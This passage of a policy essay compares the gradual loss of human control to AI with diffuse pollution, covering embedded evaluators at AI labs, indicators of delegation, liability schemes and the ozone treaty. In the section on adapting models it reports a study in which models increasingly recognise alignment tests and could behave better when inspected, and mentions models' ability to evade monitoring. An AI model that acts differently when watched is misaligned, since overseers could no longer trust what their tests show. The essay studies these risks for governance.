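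METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose whether a redaction affected them, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to supply the full report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. White's letter also summarises the main finding, which is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the acceleration.

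OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they would examine its safeguards, its monitoring systems and how well its models follow their intended aims. The work is narrower than Anthropic's arrangement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site spent reviewing whether the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed that it fell short of the promise but welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's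 voluntary decision to let them in.

Even with complete access, evaluators would learn more about models than about their effects on society. They can test whether a model deceives its users, but not whether a benefits office still has anyone who can decide an appeal. METR's report on Anthropic comes closest to measuring such effects, because it examines an organisation that is handing its own work to AI. But it measured the speed of research, which doesn't show how well the scientists understand their results. With the same access, METR could ask which research decisions staff could still make without Claude. Evaluators could also check developers' figures on delegation and dependence, which outsiders now have to take on trust.

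### Losses that nobody can count

Some losses of control may never show up in any data. Much of people's influence depends on what others expect them to do. For example, a government that depends on its civil servants may drop a bad policy because it fears a strike. If software removes that fear, the civil servants lose influence even though the same people make each decision and do just as well on skill tests. This loss would show only if they went on strike and it had no effect. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that the protection people get from being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

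Changes in values are even harder to measure. If AI gradually shapes what people want, they may report in every survey that they are getting what they want. Researchers who choose what to measure live in the same culture, so they could come to see an old form of influence as not worth measuring. A bad indicator can also do harm, because an office that scores 90% on it can cite that score in response to complaints.

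An incomplete indicator can still reveal a trend if it is incomplete in the same way each time. Suppose a survey finds only half of the decisions that small firms delegate. If the true number goes from 20,000 to 40,000 to 80,000, the survey records 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000, which is too low each time but still shows the doubling. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies similar reasoning to armed forces. It warns that people may not notice subtle losses of control until they have already given up authority, but suggests that researchers might infer the loss from studies over time before the worst effects arrive.

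This works only while the error stays constant. If firms got better at hiding their use of AI, the survey could show a plateau while delegation kept rising. The trend in Claude's feedback data is uncertain for much the same reason. Using indicators that fail in different ways gives some protection, because a firm that hides its AI use from a survey would still have trouble faking a test of its staff.

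The reply doesn't apply to what can't be observed at all, such as the fear of a strike that never happens. But it is a strong reason to begin with crude measures rather than wait for good ones. A benefits office that tested its caseworkers on 200 closed files in 2026, at two hours each, would spend 400 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year. If it waited until 2031, it could design a better test, but it could no longer test its staff as they were in 2026.

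## What the cases share and where AI differs from pollution

The six environmental cases all tried to stop small harms from adding up, with very different results.

| Case | Thing protected | Unit | Limit | Who must act | Small sources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental reviews | Any affected resource, such as a trout stream | Each agency chooses | None | Federal agencies | Agencies had to count them until 2025–26 | Published studies, some delays, no ceiling on harm |
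| Blueberry River treaty case | A way of life based on hunting | None in the ruling, hectares in the 2023 agreement | No significant loss of treaty rights, then 750 hectares of new oil and gas disturbance | The province | Every permit adds to the total | A cap on new disturbance and money for restoration |
| Dutch nitrogen rules | Bogs, heaths and other habitats | Moles per hectare a year | A critical value for each habitat | Permit authorities and the state | Exempt until 2019, and probably again from 2027 | Stalled projects, many habitats still overloaded |
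| Chesapeake Bay | Oxygen and clear water | Pounds a year | 185.9 million pounds of nitrogen in 2010, since revised | Six states and Washington, D.C. | Mostly voluntary measures with subsidies | 57% of the nitrogen cut by the 2025 deadline |
| US sulphur trading | Lakes, forests and, as it turned out, health | Tons a year | 8.95 million tons | Power companies | Nearly every fossil-fuel generating unit needed allowances | Emissions down by about two-thirds from 1990 to 2010 |
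| EU PFAS restriction | Health and the environment | Type of use | A proposed ban with exemptions | Manufacturers and sellers | Banned unless exempt | Not yet law |

Pollution fell most where regulators could measure each source, a binding limit applied, and owners had equipment that worked. American power stations and the sewage plants around Chesapeake Bay met all three conditions. Federal agencies under NEPA wrote thousands of pages but had no limit to compare the harm with. The Dutch had precise limits, but judges enforced them mainly by blocking new permits, which can stop a total from rising but does little to reduce it. In British Columbia, a court could act without a number because one government was responsible for the total.

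Six hand-picked cases can't prove that these features caused the reductions. Governments may set strict limits mainly where cuts are cheap, and cheaper rail freight for low-sulphur coal explains part of the fall in sulphur. Chesapeake Bay is a fairer comparison, because wastewater plants and farms there shared one limit over the same years. The plants, which had binding permits, made most of the nitrogen cuts, but they were also easier to clean up, so the permits may explain only part of the difference. Nelson also argues, from theory, that well-enforced mandates are more reliable than subsidies or information, because contributors can ignore information and turn down a subsidy.

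### Reduce, offset, restore or cope

A government that wanted to limit the loss of human control could use any of Nelson's four strategies: reduce the harm, offset it, restore what people have lost, or help them cope. She considers reduction the most reliable because it prevents the damage, while the other three can fail after the damage has happened. She also favours limits on the condition of what is being protected over rules about equipment, because such limits become stricter for each contributor as the number of contributors grows. For example, if an office must keep 20 caseworkers who can decide a difficult claim alone, that requirement gets harder to meet with each AI system it adds, whereas a rule that a person must sign every decision is the same whether the office has five systems or 200.

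Offsets are a poor fit for AI because one kind of influence rarely makes up for another. Nelson also warns about promises of "no net loss" that assume things will get worse anyway. Suppose an office has 100 skilled caseworkers and expects ten to retire. If it persuades five of the ten to stay and automates five other jobs, it can report no net loss, because it has the 90 skilled caseworkers it expected to have.

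Restoration often falls on someone who didn't cause the damage. Japan can make landowners clean up contaminated soil even if they didn't contaminate it. A minister who wanted to rebuild an appeals service would likewise inherit the problem from managers who had left and perhaps from a supplier that had closed.

Coping measures let the harmful activity continue. In Australia's Murray-Darling Basin, governments bought back water rights from farmers to leave more water in the rivers. After farmers lobbied for another approach, governments also began watering some wetlands artificially, which costs more but burdens farmers less. For AI, coping measures would include manual backup procedures and income for people who lose their jobs. Backup procedures would help a hospital treat patients during a software failure, but they wouldn't give the public more say over a health service that worked perfectly.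 Reducing the activity therefore suits a short list of functions that people want to keep for themselves, while coping suits functions where they mainly fear breakdowns.

### Delegation as the benefit

Pollution is usually a by-product. A scrubber can remove the sulphur from a power station's smoke, and customers still get their electricity. But a benefits office buys software so that fewer people have to decide claims. The savings come from delegating those decisions to the software, so limiting the delegation reduces the savings.

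But environmental law also limits things that people want for themselves. Irrigators in the Murray-Darling Basin want the water, and gas companies in Blueberry's territory needed the cleared land. Regulators of water and fisheries have long had to limit the benefit itself, so AI governance may have more to learn from them than from regulators of smoke.

Part of the harm from AI is also a by-product. The office wants quick decisions and gains nothing from having staff who can't make decisions themselves. Having caseworkers decide some claims to stay in practice is the closest equivalent to a scrubber. Suppose the office has 1,000 claims and saves $50 on each one it delegates to AI. If it delegates 900 and leaves the other 100 to caseworkers, it still saves $45,000 of a possible $50,000.

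It would preserve skills but not bargaining power, because an employer that needs a tenth of its former labour has less reason to fear a strike. AI therefore still differs from pollution in its effect on bargaining power.

### Disagreement about the limit

Hardly anyone wants a dead zone in Chesapeake Bay, but many people want AI to make more decisions. Some also doubt that losing relative power is a harm if everyone lives better, and more data can't settle that disagreement.

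The law can still set limits that people disagree about. Nelson points out that a legal right to a healthy environment limits damage without specifying a number, and courts decide case by case what counts as healthy and when other interests justify more damage. People who disagree about how much to delegate to AI may also agree that they should be able to change their minds. For example, someone who expects software to decide appeals better than people do can accept a rule that keeps some people able to decide them, in case that expectation is wrong.

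That agreement would cover only a minimum, and even the minimum costs money. Voters might also knowingly give up an ability, as most people have given up growing their own food. A regulator that overruled them to protect human control would take away some of that control.

### Models and companies that adapt

Unlike nitrogen, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. In November 2026 METR described a study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment, meaning how well a model follows its intended aims, and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test could behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

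Developers can adapt too, as a dispute over a proposed speed limit for AI shows. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called pretraining loss a good candidate for one of the measures used to set such limits.

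Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but identified three drawbacks. First, the loss leaves out what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but also a lower score on Anthropic's index of general ability (137 against 149), according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first. Second, a developer could easily change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, companies that could do no more pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

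Polluters have always adapted too, which is why lawmakers moved from local air standards to a cap on total sulphur and are now trying to regulate PFAS as a family. Kaplan similarly proposes tracking the loss alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also wants more attention paid to how much of the model-building work is done by AI and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

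An inspector who wants to measure lost skills can avoid the models' adaptation altogether by testing the staff instead of the software.

### Months against decades

The Chesapeake Bay clean-up is now scheduled to take 57 years, while AI developers replace their best models several times a year. There is some evidence that AI progress has sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 models tested on the same unseen sample of the company's code. Loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, nine months of the recent progress would have taken more than five years.

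The acceleration may not last. Replying to the analysis, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. That would explain a sudden jump around February without any lasting change in speed. This account is plausible, and it makes the new rate a poor basis for forecasts. But a regulator that needs five years to restrict one chemical could be too slow to respond even to a one-off jump.

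Better models also don't immediately change how people work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasts implied that AI could complete much longer tasks 80% of the time than it did in the companies' own work, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Offices may take longer still to adopt AI, because they have contracts, unions and old databases. The loss of human control depends on adoption, so regulators have more time than the pace of new models suggests.

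They would lose that time if they wrote rules for particular models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so a threshold for a model could go out of date along with the test it relies on. A requirement to keep 20 capable caseworkers doesn't need rewriting when a better model comes out.

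### Skills that may not return

The air clears within weeks after a power station stops burning coal, but workers who have come to depend on AI don't automatically regain their skills when their office stops using it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this kind of dependence enfeeblement and counts it among the systemic risks for which responsibility is spread across many actors.

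Recovery depends heavily on how many skilled people remain. Suppose each experienced caseworker can train one newcomer every three years, newcomers can then train others, and nobody leaves. An office with ten experienced caseworkers gets back to 20 in three years. An office with two has four after three years, eight after six, 16 after nine and 32 after twelve, so it takes twelve years to pass 20. An office with none has to hire from elsewhere, and it can't if every other office has made the same choice.

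Environmental damage can be as permanent as the loss of skills. Nobody can bring back an extinct fish, and PFAS will stay in the water for generations. Skills may be easier to recover, because people write down what they know. AI could help as a tutor, though someone who already understood the work would have to check what it taught, at least at first.

The harm from AI is permanent, like PFAS contamination and extinction but unlike sulphur pollution. This is a reason for AI governance to borrow from rules that try to prevent permanent damage, rather than from a market in which an office could exceed its limit this year and make up for it later.

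### A regulator that needs the software

AI could weaken regulators' ability to supervise it, whereas nitrogen in a river doesn't impair inspectors' skills. An agency that supervises AI may have a small staff and thousands of registrations to read, so it would have good reason to use AI itself. Its officials could then lose the skills they are supposed to protect in others, and they would find it harder to restrict a supplier whose software they needed to do their jobs.

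Shared software can also hide mistakes. Suppose a benefits office's AI gets 20 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and the inspectors use a similar model that would make 15 of the same mistakes. The inspectors will catch at most five, so the agency will report an error rate of at most 0.5% when the true rate is 2%.

Regulators have never been fully independent of the industries they supervise, though. The EU relied on chemical companies for data about PFAS, and the Chesapeake states rely on a model that credits them for their own measures. An agency that refused to use AI might also fall so far behind that nobody had to take it seriously. It would do better to use the software and keep a small team that works without it. If that team read 300 of the benefits decisions chosen at random, it would probably find about six errors, while the software's report would imply only one or two. The gap would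 be a sign that the software was missing most of the mistakes.

A team like this is cheap, but its budget is easy to cut because it repeats work that the software has apparently already done. Parliament would have to protect its funding in advance. Polluters can weaken regulators through lobbying, but AI could also weaken regulators' ability to notice the harm, and environmental law has no tested remedy for that.

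### Too small to matter

Almost every contributor to a diffuse harm can argue that its own share makes no difference. In 2003 the EPA refused to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. When Massachusetts and others sued, the agency argued that courts could not hear the case because these emissions contributed too little to the plaintiffs' losses, especially since emissions from China and India were likely to grow.

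The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Rising seas were already covering land that Massachusetts owned, and the state could sue even though many others suffered the same harm. Agencies usually deal with large problems in stages, so the Court also rejected the assumption that nobody can challenge a "small incremental step". A remedy only had to reduce the risk to some extent.

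The ruling in *Massachusetts v. EPA* offers limited help to people harmed by small contributors. The Court gave Massachusetts special consideration because it is a state, and American transport produced a sizeable share of the world's carbon dioxide, more than 6%. A claimant who sued one accountancy firm for replacing its trainees with AI would have a much weaker case.

EPA returned to the argument on 12 February 2026, when it repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles contribute to dangerous pollution, along with every standard based on that finding. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the standards futile because they can't have any material effect on global climate change. EPA also expects the repeal to save Americans over $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs. If that estimate is correct, it is a reason to reconsider the standards, but not to treat small contributions as harmless.

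*Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) shows how EPA changed its test for endangerment. In 2009 the agency asked whether greenhouse gases from all sources endanger people, and then whether vehicles contribute to them. It now asks whether the yearly emissions of new American vehicles endanger people by themselves. If twenty sources each produce 5% of a dangerous total, the 2009 test lets a regulator act against all twenty, but the new test may not let it act against any. Kranz and colleagues see deep tensions between the new approach and the 2007 ruling, and opponents have challenged the repeal in court. A law on delegated decisions would have to tell the regulator to assess the combined harm from all sources first, as EPA did in 2009.

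In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice concluded that an injured country may bring a claim against one contributor without suing the others. It noted that scientists can calculate each country's share of past and present emissions. To get compensation, the injured country must still prove a "sufficiently direct and certain" connection between the contributor's breach and its own losses. The Court did not accept some governments' argument that nobody could link one country's conduct to a particular loss, or others' argument that judges should presume the link. Foster (2025) reads the opinion as outlining how a country could prove the link.

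The opinion also addresses two problems that a claim like Blueberry's would face over AI. First, private firms need no permit to replace their staff, but a government can be responsible under the opinion for failing to regulate private companies with proper care. Second, citizens who have each lost very little make poor claimants, but every country has an interest in the climate, so even an uninjured country may demand that another stop its breach, though it can't claim compensation for itself. However, the opinion is not binding, and the Court based it on climate treaties and established customary law. Governments have accepted no comparable duty to preserve human control, and nobody has calculated each country's share of the loss of that control.

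Most small contributors will never be taken to court, and Nelson describes several ways to cover them without requiring a full permit from each. In the Australian state of Victoria, everyone whose activity risks pollution has a duty to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Owners of boat moorings on the Great Barrier Reef may have to pay into a fund for repairing the marine park. The Seychelles began its shark recovery plan by recording who catches sharks on a small scale, so that it could introduce restrictions in phases. A government could start the same way by asking small firms to report what they delegate to AI, well before deciding whether to limit them.

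### A bill for the largest contributors

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes making companies pay for the public costs of AI. The model is Vermont's climate law, under which any company that emitted more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over about twenty years owes a share of what climate change costs the state, whether or not the company was careless. The state spends the money on repairs and on preparing for future disasters.

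Under Frazier's plan, AI developers might pay part of the cost of recovering from cyberattacks that their models made easier, and large employers might pay to support and retrain workers they replaced with AI. Critics could object that a carmaker doesn't pay for accidents that drivers cause. Frazier answers that carmakers do pay for defects, and that developers who can't make a model resistant to serious misuse shouldn't release it. That answer works better for cyberattacks than for unemployment, because software that replaces a clerk does what the customer bought it to do.

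The plan depends on dividing the bill fairly, which Frazier calls "a big if". Carbon dioxide emissions can be added up in tonnes, but AI's effects on jobs have no common unit. Suppose a state spends $100 million on retraining, and two developers supply all the AI that employers there use. One has 80% of the users, mostly people who want help with emails. The other has 20% of the users but sold the software that replaced 80% of the displaced workers. The first developer owes $80 million if the state divides the bill by users and $20 million if it divides it by jobs lost. To count those jobs, the state would have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of recessions, imports and ordinary turnover.

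A fund like this could discourage the fastest replacement of workers if companies knew about the charge in advance. It would also help people cope and pay for some restoration. But it would miss thousands of small employers, and money for retraining doesn't restore anyone's influence over a ministry or a newspaper. An employer that could easily afford the charge might treat paying it as permission to replace workers.

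### What the ozone treaty had

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push countries as well as companies to replace people with AI, since a government that holds back may fall behind. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known environmental treaty to overcome this kind of pressure. Its members have phased out almost 99% of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

Regulators under the Montreal Protocol could measure ozone-depleting chemicals and weight them by the damage they do. A tonne of CFC-11, once a common refrigerant, counts as one unit, and a tonne of halon 1301, a fire-fighting gas, counts as ten. The treaty limits how much each country makes and consumes, so officials never had to inspect every refrigerator. Manufacturers found substitutes for most uses. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and rich members gave poorer ones money and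 extra time to comply.

An invented example shows why trade measures and payments matter. Suppose two countries each gain 10 by letting AI replace people freely, but each country that does so makes both lose 7. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything. If both go ahead, each loses 4 overall (10 − 14). Yet each is 3 better off going ahead, whatever the other does. If one country holds back and uses trade restrictions to take 4 from the other for going ahead, the other is better off holding back too. The first country could instead pay the other 4 to hold back. The other would then get 4 instead of 3, and the first would lose 4 instead of 7.

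AI meets some of these conditions. Governments can count compute, and developers may agree on pretraining loss as a second measure, but neither measures lost human control. There is also no agreed equivalent of the ozone weights. A few companies make the most advanced chips and models, just as a few made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals. But anyone can copy a downloadable model for almost nothing, whereas every tonne of refrigerant has to be manufactured.

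AI that replaces staff has only a partial substitute. A refrigerator works well with another gas, but an office that uses AI to advise caseworkers instead of replacing them has to keep paying the caseworkers. Trade restrictions could cover chips more easily than models, which can cross borders as files, and DeepSeek's success after American export controls suggests that even restrictions on chips have limits. Payments are the easiest condition to meet, because rich countries could help others keep trained staff in courts and ministries if they wanted to.

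Not every use of AI needs a treaty, however. Damage to the ozone layer reaches every country, whereas one country's loss of human control harms others mostly through competition. A government can keep people in charge of benefit appeals without waiting for an agreement, because it doesn't compete with other countries for claimants. Acting alone is harder in export industries and the armed forces, where a country that kept people in charge could lose customers to foreign competitors or be defeated in a war.
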